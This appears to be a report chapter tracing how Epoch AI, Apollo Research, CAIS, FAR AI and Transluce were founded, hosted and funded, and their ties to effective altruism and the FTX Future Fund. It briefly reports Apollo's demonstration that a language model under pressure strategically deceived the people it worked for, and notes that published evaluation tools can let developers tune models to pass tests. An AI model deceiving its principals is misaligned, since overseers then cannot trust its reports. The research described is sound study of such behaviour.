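Jaime Sevilla and Marius Hobbhahn were both doctoral students when they helped start Epoch AI in 2022. Hobbhahn was still writing his thesis when he launched Apollo Research the next year. Neither had the years at OpenAI that led funders and companies to listen to Christiano and Barnes. Both organizations began under the legal status of Rethink Priorities, a research charity in the effective altruism (EA) movement. Peter Wildeford and Marcus A. Davis founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 to compare ways of doing good, and its staff have studied subjects from shrimp farming to AI policy.

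### What the host supplied

Rethink Priorities grew from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to nearly 50 in four years, so it had to become good at hiring, payroll and contracts. In September 2022 it began offering those skills to other projects through a Special Projects Program. It said it would incubate some projects itself, with its own staff working on them until they ended or became independent. For a fee, it would also act as fiscal sponsor to outside teams, whose founders kept control of their decisions. Epoch, which it was already hosting, was a sponsored project, and Apollo later became one. Both teams arrived with their own plans, so "incubation" slightly overstates Rethink Priorities' role.

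Besides the tax status, accounts and payroll that fiscal sponsors usually provide, Rethink Priorities ran hiring rounds and helped staff apply for American and British visas. A group of researchers with a grant but no legal entity cannot sponsor a visa itself. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* reports that by the end of 2025 the organization had taken on 114 people for its projects, including 42 it had recruited itself, and had sponsored 32 successful visa applications.

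Rethink Priorities gave teams limited help in connecting with funders. In late 2023 it told applicants that it would coordinate and review their grant applications but would not write them or speak to funders for them. It also wanted applicants who already had funding or expected to get some. Founders still had to win grants themselves, though having Rethink Priorities' name on an application probably reassured funders that someone competent would handle the accounts.

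Fees for new projects now typically start at 14%. At that rate, the fee on all of Epoch's first grant of $1.96 million would have been about $274,000. Two employees on the salaries Epoch advertised in 2022, $60,000 to $80,000, would have earned roughly that much in two years. The fee seems reasonable for bookkeeping, recruitment, visas and legal cover together, though it would be high for bookkeeping alone.

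Sponsored projects also had to follow the charity's employment rules, including its conflict-of-interest policy, and accept its financial oversight. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* conceded that working within another organization's procedures limits a team's flexibility, but argued that this matters less to new organizations because they face so many other decisions and benefit from having some structure already in place.

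To leave, a team had to set up its own legal entity and move its staff, contracts and money there. Epoch and Apollo each took more than two and a half years to do so. Rethink Priorities' own AI policy team was an example of incubation in the stricter sense. It became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and was due to separate fully in 2026, partly because it needed different operational support. Teams can also change hosts, as Truthful AI, led by the former FHI researcher Owain Evans, did when it moved to Rethink Priorities from another sponsor.

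### Epoch AI

Epoch grew out of a list of machine learning papers compiled by Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla said he had been surprised during his doctorate that nobody was systematically tracking AI progress. He knew of very little beyond OpenAI's 2018 analysis of computing power. He and Villalobos went through about a hundred important papers and recorded the size of each model and how much computation its developers had used to train it.

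Developers often don't report how much computation they used to train a model, so someone has to work out which chips they used, how many, and for how long. Epoch later made two estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra, one from the hardware Google probably had and the other by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose training computation Epoch had already estimated. The estimates roughly agreed, at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though Sevilla warned that the figure could be wrong by a factor of five.

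The early work led to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a paper published in early 2022 that covered more than 100 models. The Economist and the OECD featured it. Before they had an organization, Epoch's founders therefore had a result that outsiders could check. This was almost the reverse of Redwood, which raised millions of dollars with very little research to show.

Epoch dates its founding to April 2022. The launch announcement named seven founders: Sevilla, Villalobos, Hobbhahn, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Eduardo Infante-Roldán and Anson Ho. Epoch's early staff biographies list Sevilla as an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Heim as primarily a researcher at GovAI. Besiroglu had worked at FHI, MIT and the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Epoch AI. Three of the seven thus had a tie to FHI or to an organization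 that its former staff had helped build. Villalobos had been a software engineer, and Ho had a physics degree.

Some early employees also came from related organizations. Ben Cottier had been a research fellow at Rethink Priorities, and Keith Wynroe had been an analyst at the Forethought Foundation, another effective altruism research group.

Open Philanthropy was involved with Epoch from the beginning, and was its adviser, its funder and one of its intended readers. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy advised Epoch, as did Neil Thompson of MIT. Epoch said it worked closely with Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities' AI governance team, and wanted its forecasts to inform grantmakers, policymakers and researchers. One of its first publications explained a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $1.96 million, a grant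 that *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists under risks from advanced AI. Epoch published its data, so outsiders could at least check the numbers.

That grant was the only large one Epoch had received when it published its *2022 impact report*. At the time, it had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees, and was seeking $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023. Open Philanthropy gave it $6,922,565 in April 2023, more than the target, and $4,132,488 a year later. The researcher Carl Shulman gave $100,000 in March 2023. Open Philanthropy provided almost 99% of the money from the pre-2025 donations of at least $70,000 that Epoch AI lists.

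Epoch became legally independent around the start of 2025. Rethink Priorities still listed it among the projects it supported in 2024, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI* names Rethink Priorities as the charity that received $600,000 for Epoch from Jaan Tallinn's 2024 grant round. Epoch dates that donation to January 2025. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* describes Epoch as a 501(c)(3) organization in its own right. That page includes Tallinn's donation but not the grants Epoch received in spring 2025, so Epoch was probably independent by then.

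Sevilla most wanted governments to use Epoch's work. He told Filan he suspected that American officials had looked at Epoch's data when they chose a threshold for an executive order on AI. The order placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level no model had yet reached but companies might soon attempt. He had no proof, but few other public sources had the data needed to identify that level.

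Epoch meets the middle threshold for a link to EA. Heim's job at GovAI is evidence of a personnel link, and Open Philanthropy's first grant to Epoch is evidence of a funding link. However, the original idea for Epoch came from a doctoral student's irritation with the academic literature, and its method was ordinary data collection.

### Hobbhahn's path to Apollo

Hobbhahn studied computer science and machine learning at Tübingen in Germany, where he began a doctorate in 2020 on making a family of statistical methods fast enough for large models. He also published safety research on the Alignment Forum, a site run by the team behind LessWrong.

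In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) awarded Marius Hobbhahn $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research alongside his doctorate. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, by the same grantmaking team, gives two reasons for the award, his record of posts on the Alignment Forum and his membership of a highly selective German scholarship foundation. Any university would recognize the scholarship, but the posts would have meant little to a funder who did not read the forum.

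Hobbhahn dates his part-time research fellowship at Epoch to June 2022, a month before the stipend was awarded, and Epoch had already named him as a founder. For most of the following year he combined his doctorate with the stipend and the part-time job. The job ended in April 2023, at about the time the nine-month stipend ran out, and he co-founded Apollo in May.

The launch post listed eight starting members, many of whom had worked together before. They included Lee Sharkey as head of research strategy, Chris Akin as chief operating officer and Dan Braun as lead engineer. Of the eight, Beren Millidge soon left on good terms, and Jérémy Scheurer was not due to join for a few months.

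Apollo Research planned to study deception, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but hides that it does not. Part of the team would test models' behaviour and part would examine their internal workings, since a capable enough model might fool any test of behaviour alone. The founders described their plan as narrower than that of ARC Evals, the team that became METR, but said that having several "somewhat uncorrelated" evaluation teams would be worthwhile even if the plans were the same. Apollo's staff and methods were fairly independent of ARC's, but Open Philanthropy, Apollo's main early funder, also supported ARC.

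Apollo had some starter funding from a source not named in the post, and estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for start-up costs, about $135,000 more than the shortfall. The award came so soon after the launch that Apollo and Open Philanthropy had probably been talking before the public appeal. Open Philanthropy later added $2,178,700 for general support.

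| Date | What Hobbhahn or Apollo received | From | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | Doctoral training | Max Planck research school, Tübingen | Academic |
| June 2022 | Part-time research job | Epoch | EA-linked (middle threshold) |
| July 2022 | $30,103 stipend | LTFF | EA |
| May 2023 | Legal host, payroll and hiring | Rethink Priorities | EA |
| June 2023 | $1,535,480 start-up grant | Open Philanthropy | EA |
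| Later | $2,178,700 for general support | Open Philanthropy | EA |

The start-up grant was 51 times the stipend Hobbhahn had received 11 months earlier. No AI company appears in the table, and the rationalist network appears only indirectly, through the forum where LTFF's grantmakers found his work. Hobbhahn trained in academia, but from the summer of 2022 every organization that paid or hosted him to work on AI safety was part of the EA network or closely linked to it.

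The links were connected through Epoch, except for LTFF's stipend, which supported Hobbhahn's own research. Rethink Priorities was Epoch's legal host throughout Hobbhahn's time there, so its staff very likely knew of him before Apollo needed a sponsor. Open Philanthropy was funding Epoch and had an adviser there.

Apollo meets the middle threshold only if a job at Epoch counts as a job at an EA organization. The stipend, the sponsor and the grants are evidence about money. Someone who regards Epoch as simply a research group would place Apollo at the broad threshold, based on Hobbhahn's record alone. The backgrounds of the other starting members could settle which threshold applies.

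Apollo also raised money through Manifund, a funding platform that lets chosen individuals decide where donors' money goes. Some people on the platform had reservations about Apollo's cost per person. In a reply on the Manifund page *Apollo Research*, the team pointed out that it had to pay for computing, pensions, insurance, visas and an office, which independent researchers usually leave out of their applications. A sponsor can handle these things for a new team, but that doesn't remove their cost.

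Within its first year, Apollo demonstrated for the UK's AI Safety Summit that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive the people it was working for. A workshop at a major machine learning conference accepted the paper describing this work, according to Apollo Research (2024). The team had planned to leave Rethink Priorities after six to 12 months, but it stayed until January 2026, when Apollo became a public benefit corporation.

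### Who could use the route

Akin has said that Rethink Priorities' sponsorship let Apollo launch far more quickly than it could have on its own, and Sevilla has said that it saved Epoch hundreds of hours. Both remarks appear in Rethink Priorities' own publicity, but they are believable. Before the launch, Hobbhahn worried that operations would hold Apollo back, but he later wrote that he was no longer worried about this.

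Drawing on this experience, he argued later in 2023 that the field needed many more organizations because the existing ones were turning away too many capable people. He thought the applicants to Apollo's latest hiring round alone could probably staff a handful of new groups. He admitted that he was biased because he had just founded an organization himself.

Money was a bigger obstacle than operations. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied to Hobbhahn that the funder would be excited to support some new safety organizations, but that someone who tried to start one would not necessarily find it easy to raise money there. A manager at LTFF expected his fund to prioritize independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations. Someone could therefore receive a stipend like Hobbhahn's and still fail to get the much larger grant they would need next.

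Another reader objected to the whole idea, arguing that more organizations mean more chances for dangerous information to leak and for groups to fall out. This reader wanted new teams to work under the control of established ones. Fiscal sponsorship slightly resembles that arrangement because the sponsor is the legal employer, but Rethink Priorities left research decisions to the founders, so its sponsorship would not have met the objection.

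The sponsor also chose whom to help. In 2022 it asked for projects that fitted its mission, and said it was open to any initiative "in the EA space" and especially interested in very large longtermist ones. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects. Some of the others may have had no money or changed their minds, so these figures don't show that it turned them down for lack of connections. But people who had never heard of EA were unlikely to express interest.

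A founder without EA ties could have found a legal host elsewhere. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organizations, lists the Players Philanthropy Fund, a general-purpose sponsor with more than 600 charitable projects. Such a sponsor could handle grants and accounts, but it would not have brought a founder into contact with Open Philanthropy's advisers and grantees. Rethink Priorities probably saved Epoch and Apollo a lot of time, but Open Philanthropy's money did more to make it possible for them to operate at the size they did.

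### Kidd's argument and the newer incubators

Ryan Kidd, who helped to build MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors, thinks the field undervalues founders. He says researchers and prolific writers get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, so potential founders take research jobs instead. He blames the academic habits of the EA and rationalist movements, career advisers who promote research, and funders who have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations. He also thinks the sceptical, cautious people who worry most about AI seldom enjoy founding things.

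Kidd's main evidence is that mentor applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of people working in safety research grew only 1.25-fold. This is good evidence of a shortage of places, but weaker evidence that low status is the cause, because a shortage of grants would produce the same figures. Kidd acknowledged that many of his claims had little support and that, as a founder himself, he had a conflict of interest.

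Some people think the field lacks good ideas rather than founders. Kidd replied that many research plans could already absorb more staff, and that if ideas were scarce, funders should be trying more of them. Others worry that fast growth would lower standards, but he argued that grantmakers and training programmes could still be selective. In response to the belief that great founders succeed without help, he pointed to Y Combinator as evidence that help at least does no harm.

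His list of successful founders complicates the complaint about status, because it includes Hobbhahn, Barnes, Shlegeris and Evans, who all kept doing or directing research after founding an organization. They may have founded organizations as a way to get their research done, and Epoch fits this pattern too.

Several incubators now look for founders more actively than Rethink Priorities did. Catalyze Impact exists to incubate AI safety research organizations, something forum users had requested for years. Seldon Lab runs a 12-week programme in San Francisco. Halcyon Futures and Constellation also support new founders, and the Safe AI Fund offers investment and mentoring to start-ups that build safety tools. Kidd thinks these programmes arrived late and still have too little standing.

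The newer programmes could reach people whom the older route missed, such as an engineer with a good idea but no colleagues and no record on the forums. Even a researcher with a forum record could struggle to get help. One who had posted work on LessWrong told Hobbhahn's readers in 2023 that a few incubators and venture funds had rejected them, and that a co-founder would have improved some of the applications. Whether the newer programmes do better depends on where they recruit. Kidd recalled that without Lightcone's workshop in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the connections he needed to expand MATS. He has proposed, among other things, that Constellation and similar offices hold events for aspiring founders, which would most help people who already know that such offices exist.

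## Doctoral students and professors as founders: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and Transluce

Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo before he had finished his doctorate. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave finished theirs at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. That same year, Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety and Gleave co-founded FAR AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, co-founded Transluce in 2024. Hendrycks, Gleave and Steinhardt had all published enough machine learning research that people who didn't know them could judge their work without reading forum posts. Hendrycks and Gleave got most of their funding from Open Philanthropy, which had already helped pay for their studies.

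### What a university laboratory lacks

A professor's research staff consists mostly of doctoral students. They cost little, but they need to publish under their own names, and they leave after a few years. Experiments on large models also need experienced software engineers, and few universities can pay them anything close to a company salary. The experiments often need more computing power than an academic grant covers, and grants take months to arrive. Professors also have to teach. An expansion at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had already fallen through, partly because the researcher involved wanted to spend a donation on outside engineers.

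The director of a nonprofit can set salaries, rent chips and drop a failing project without asking a faculty. In an appeal on the funding platform Manifund, Steinhardt's nonprofit, Transluce, set a one-year fundraising target of $11 million. It planned to spend 60% of its funding on expanding its existing research, with more engineers, ten times as much computing and a team to run the infrastructure. It also said it regularly won staff over the top AI companies. Gleave came to his nonprofit straight from a university, but *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* doesn't mention universities when it promises recruits the rigor of a frontier lab, the pace of a start-up and the mission of a nonprofit.

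Steinhardt kept his professorship, so he has the freedom of a nonprofit without giving up a secure job. Hendrycks and Gleave were new graduates with no such job to return to, and had to choose between a nonprofit, a company and several more years of applying for academic posts.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, led the academics who opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with money from Open Philanthropy, which had only just made existential risk from AI a priority. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said in Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) that others were neglecting these risks partly because they seemed speculative. Russell's reputation probably made the subject seem much less speculative to doctoral students choosing a thesis.

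According to its *AI Funding for Individuals Work and Study Support*, Open Philanthropy also recommended $500,000 over two years for a collaboration between the center and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

Gleave is the clearest example of a founder trained at Russell's center. He belonged to the center, Russell supervised his doctorate, and an Open Philanthropy fellowship funded him, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. Hendrycks and Steinhardt were also at Berkeley, but their best-documented tie is to each other. They co-wrote the paper that introduced MMLU, for years one of the most common knowledge tests for language models. Two of their co-authors on it, Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika, were still publishing with Hendrycks in April 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Work overview*. Berkeley's wider machine learning community therefore mattered at least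 as much as Russell's center.

A doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is evidence of an academic background, because Stuart Russell chose the students and Berkeley awarded the degrees. This holds even though an effective altruism (EA) funder helped start the center. Treating it as an EA organization would mean counting many students as part of EA when they only wanted to work with Russell.

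### The Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco in 2022. It had more than a dozen employees when TIME profiled Hendrycks in 2023. CAIS does research, tries to draw more people into the field, and campaigns. It also gives other researchers things that university laboratories lack, including computing power, funding and teaching materials.

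Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million and lists three other grants, which Good Ventures dates to 2023.

| Award date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | General support | $5,160,000 |
| February 2023 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes | $1,433,000 |
| April 2023 | General support | $4,025,729 |
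| October 2023 | "Exit grant" | $1,866,559 |
| | Total | $12,485,288 |

FTX's charitable arm had also given CAIS $6.5 million, and since FTX collapsed in November 2022, its money probably arrived before Open Philanthropy's.

Open Philanthropy and FTX gave about $19 million in total, but critics and journalists have published lower figures. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a profile of Hendrycks, says Open Philanthropy gave at least $6.6 million, which matches its first two grants. In 2024, Pirate Wires gave a figure of around $10 million, close to the total of the first three. A forum post gave $13 million for both funders, which is the first two Open Philanthropy grants plus the FTX money.

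Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes the last grant as roughly a year of operating support, and the word "exit" means that Open Philanthropy did not intend to keep funding CAIS. Neither description of the grant explains why. The grant came 11 months after the first one and five months after the campaign that made CAIS famous.

CAIS also had some support from outside EA. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hendrycks became a 2023 early career fellow of its AI2050 programme. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

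### What Hendrycks has said about effective altruism

Hendrycks has acknowledged the EA movement's influence on him but denied belonging to it. *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, the forum post with the $13 million total, collects press coverage of both statements. It cites a July 2023 Boston Globe profile for the claim that EA had influenced him since his first year at university, and adds that he took part in a programme run by 80,000 Hours, the EA career-advice charity. According to *The Prophet from Missouri*, he also told the Globe that year that Open Philanthropy was his organization's "primary funder". In June 2024 he told Bloomberg that he was not a member of the movement. He has also named Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, written at FHI, as one reason he chose to work on AI safety.

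The forum poster found the denial hard to believe. Their evidence included Hendrycks's fear that AI could end humanity and his decision to start a nonprofit when he could have joined an AI start-up. But that fear is common among AI researchers, and plenty of people with no tie to EA prefer nonprofits. Someone replied that they, too, had accepted EA money and attended EA conferences without considering themselves "an EA", and that Hendrycks was probably being honest.

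The reply is more convincing, since a person can learn from a movement and take its grants without joining it. Still, Hendrycks made his denial to Bloomberg eight months after Open Philanthropy's last grant and well over a year after FTX's collapse had made the EA label embarrassing. The denial is good evidence of how he saw himself in 2024, but weaker evidence of what he would have said in 2022, when he was starting CAIS.

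Based on Hendrycks's record, CAIS meets the broad threshold for a link to EA but not the middle one. *The Prophet from Missouri* reports that he held fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation during his doctorate. Berkeley was already giving him colleagues and a desk, so the Open Philanthropy fellowship resembles a stipend and, like the later grants, counts as evidence about money. The 80,000 Hours programme could count as evidence about people if it gave him more than career advice, and Zhang's earlier jobs could also change the result.

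### From a single sentence to a lobbying arm

In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it, according to TIME. CAIS's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a very short text might help. A short text also left signatories free to disagree about what to do next. The statement expressed the same worry that had led Open Philanthropy to fund CAIS, so it did not separate CAIS's position from its funder's.

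American 501(c)(3) charities may do only limited lobbying, so CAIS set up a separate organization to lobby, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund's senior policy counsel said this was partly because Scott Wiener, a California state senator, had contacted CAIS, and "we wanted to have a vehicle that could do more direct policy work" (Pirate Wires). The fund co-sponsored Wiener's bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Hendrycks helped draft it, according to PrometheusRoot's *Dan Hendrycks*. Critics objected that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose tools the bill might have made more valuable. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

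### The adviser to xAI

In 2021, Hendrycks predicted on an online forum that Elon Musk would return to AI development in 2023. When reports of a new Musk company appeared, CAIS warned in its newsletter that the company would probably increase competition and leave developers less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee of the company, xAI, to ask about its approach to safety, and became its safety adviser. TIME reported that he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares. He still held the role in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

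Hendrycks told TIME that he stood by the warning, but that Musk had enough money to build a leading AI company anyway, so he preferred to advise it on making its systems safe. Anthropic's founders have used a similar argument to justify building frontier models themselves. Hendrycks risked less than they did by acting on this argument, because as an unpaid adviser he had no financial reason to want xAI to win, but he also had much less power over what the company did.

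### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement* against the company. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It ends by calling Anthropic unsafe and urging readers to reject the company's attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

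Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it. CAIS also said the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its responsible scaling policy that February and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Beth Barnes's team, which later became METR, had helped to invent responsible scaling policies.

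Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes CAIS as joining a coalition in signing the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that CAIS had led the statement and that it had more than 1,000 signatories. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Babuschkin, by then at another AI company, also signed. Hendrycks said the signatories disagreed on almost everything but saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

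This is the best evidence that Hendrycks has moved away from the EA network. Anthropic has close ties to that network, and Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to one of Anthropic's founders. An organization that still hoped for grants from the network would have had a reason to be more careful. The phrase "greater good" also reads like a criticism of how effective altruists reason.

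There are several reasons not to read too much into the statement. Open Philanthropy had announced its exit three years earlier, so CAIS did not lose that funding by criticizing Anthropic. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also signed, and his signature does not suggest that he had left the rationalist network. People in both networks have argued for years about whether Anthropic should exist. Hendrycks had also advised one of Anthropic's competitors. The statement mentions that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race but calls only Anthropic unsafe, on the grounds that only Anthropic sells itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason, but it is harder to accept from Hendrycks because he had worked with a rival.

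CAIS has clearly distanced itself from Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether it has also distanced itself from the EA funders who supported its first years, because Open Philanthropy ended its support first.

### FAR AI

Gleave and Karl Berzins started the Fund for Alignment Research, later renamed FAR AI, in July 2022. It aimed to help safety researchers by hiring contractors for them, according to EA Forum's *Fund for Alignment Research (FAR)* (2022). If a researcher had a promising plan but no staff, the organization would supply research engineers, junior scientists and people to help write up the results. The researcher stayed at their own institution and led the project. FAR AI planned to invest more in the projects that worked, and thought it might eventually employ some of the lead researchers.

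Two early projects show why an academic might want this help. One looked for ways to defeat game-playing programs that were far better than any human, and the other offered prizes for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Both required a lot of engineering for each publishable result, which makes them awkward for a doctoral student working alone.

Gleave announced FAR AI on the EA Forum in a post that also advertised jobs. Six weeks later, FAR AI, Epoch and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative scheduled a joint online session about their work and vacancies and advertised it there too. FAR AI's first applicants therefore probably included many effective altruists, even though its founder had the standard training of a machine learning researcher.

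Open Philanthropy recommended $625,000 in general support for FAR AI in December 2022 (*FAR AI — General Support (2022)*). CAIS had received more than eight times as much a month earlier. FAR AI had been operating for five months by December, so its initial funding may have come from another source. Open Philanthropy added $2.4 million for research expenses in 2024.

FAR AI grew from a staffing service for academics into something closer to an independent research institute with its own training programme. By December 2023 it was calling itself a research incubator and accelerator, had a team of 12 and had produced 13 academic papers (*What's New at FAR.AI* (2023)). It also ran a shared office with 40 members, which gave it a role in its network similar to Constellation's in Berkeley. In 2025 several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing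 Fund (SFF), committed over $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. FAR AI planned to use the money for a technical governance team, a third annual workshop and fellowships for more than 20 people a year.

FAR AI meets the broad threshold but not the middle one, judging by Gleave's record. It had an EA funder and was launched through an EA channel, and Gleave had an Open Philanthropy fellowship, but none of these is evidence about people. Gleave had also worked at DeepMind and later joined METR's board.

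### Transluce

Steinhardt had a longer career behind him than Hendrycks or Gleave. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and had worked at OpenAI. He had been a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*. His co-founder, Sarah Schwettmann, was a research scientist at MIT with a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*. She had already founded two nonprofits.

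They launched Transluce in October 2024 with a letter, also posted on LessWrong. In it, Transluce argued that companies cannot be the main judges of their own models, because they have a commercial interest in the result. Human researchers cannot keep up by reading a model's outputs one at a time, so Transluce would train AI systems to search for unwanted behaviour and explain what happens inside a model. It would publish the tools, test them on models that anyone can download, and take them to the leading companies once outsiders had checked them.

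One LessWrong reader objected to publishing the tools because developers who can run a test as often as they like can adjust a model until it passes, which makes the score much less meaningful. An evaluator that runs the test itself at least knows how many times a company has tried. Transluce publishes its tools to counter secrecy, but doing so makes this kind of gaming easier. Its methods for finding behaviour that nobody has specified in advance may be harder to train against than a fixed set of questions, but the letter did not address the objection.

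Transluce did not name its first donors in the launch letter. When it later sought $2 million of its $11 million target through Manifund, it said that about 20% of its funding already came from earned revenue, but did not name the customers. Companies that it might evaluate, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had used its software for analysing AI agents.

Neil Chowdhury, a member of Transluce's founding team, had worked on safety at OpenAI, according to MATS. Conrad Stosz, another early member and the head of governance, had led the US government's centre for AI standards. Transluce's advisers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Percy Liang of Stanford, who had supervised Steinhardt's doctorate.

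Steinhardt's fellowship at CSET, which Open Philanthropy paid to launch, meets the broad threshold. Lessie, a site that compiles professional profiles, also lists him as a former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. That would be a much stronger personal tie, but the two ties are the same kind of evidence, so together they count only once. An EA funder among the first donors would move Transluce to the middle threshold. The letter on LessWrong meets the broad threshold for a rationalist link but is weak evidence of where the founders came from.

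### Academic founders compared

| | CAIS | FAR AI | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2022 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Founders' academic posts | New doctorate (Hendrycks) | New doctorate (Gleave) | Professor and research scientist |
| Earlier EA tie | Open Philanthropy fellowship | Open Philanthropy fellowship | CSET fellowship |
| Early funders | FTX, Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Not named |
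| Documented EA threshold | Broad | Broad | Broad |

All three organizations count as linked to EA, but they depended on it to very different degrees. CAIS received about $19 million from two EA funders within roughly a year and a half. Transluce counts because of one fellowship Steinhardt held at a think tank in Washington. If that fellowship had been at almost any other policy institute, the only evidence of an EA link would be a line in an online profile.

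Open Philanthropy fellowships helped support Hendrycks and Gleave before either had an organization, so the funder already knew both men when they applied for much larger grants. This gave them an advantage over equally good students whom Open Philanthropy had never met. Doctoral students in AI safety had few other specialized fellowships to apply for, so accepting one from Open Philanthropy does not show that either man shared the movement's beliefs.

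Schmidt Sciences has also supported both men. Gleave became an AI2050 fellow in November 2025, two years after Hendrycks (*Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025)). The fellowship is for early-career researchers, and such programmes select for publication records like theirs. Redwood's founders, who started with almost no published research, would have had little to show such a funder in 2021.

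## FTX Future Fund grants and what followed the collapse

For most of 2022, young safety organizations could approach another large funder besides Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund. It opened in late February and promised money to dozens of projects and individual researchers before its staff resigned in November. FTX money also went to ARC and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Redwood Research never received its award, ARC returned the money it got, and FTX's lawyers pursued CAIS for details of what it had been paid.

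### How the fund worked

Sam Bankman-Fried, who had decided at 20 to earn as much as he could so that he could give it away, provided most of the FTX Future Fund's money. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made large contributions. In its launch post, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could distribute up to $1 billion.

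Four people ran the fund at first: Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, William MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Beckstead had a lot of grantmaking experience from Open Philanthropy, and MacAskill had co-founded the effective altruism (EA) movement. They saw their work as highly continuous with Open Philanthropy's and their outlook as very similar, and they copied its 10% cap on university overheads.

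The fund gave money in three ways. Anyone could apply to an open call, part-time grantmakers called regrantors could propose awards from budgets of their own, and the staff chose some recipients themselves. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, gave these rounded figures:

| Route | All awards | Total | AI awards | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
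| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All routes | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The open call lasted three weeks and attracted more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. The team had hoped to find founders outside its circle, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but it found few. Some readers of the update thought three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job and no ties to EA to work out a fundable idea. One reader who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter didn't hear about the fund until mid-April, after applications had closed.

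Several universities needed basic information about the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent, before they could apply. The University of California, Irvine, could not confirm that the foundation was a registered American charity, and said that without proof it would have to charge its full overhead rate.

Regrantors could give money much faster. The FTX Future Fund began with 21 of them and soon had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. When a regrantor proposed an award, the staff checked it for possible harms and conflicts of interest and usually approved it within 72 hours. They approved one award within 24 hours so that a law student could turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good their choices were, but more than half had made no grants by June.

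Beckstead and colleagues were most excited about regranting, because they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects it found. Most AI projects also got their awards this way. But the fund did not publish a list of regrantors. One reader of the update guessed that a public list would have overwhelmed regrantors with requests. Without one, founders who didn't know a regrantor had no way to find out whom to ask for money that could otherwise have come in days.

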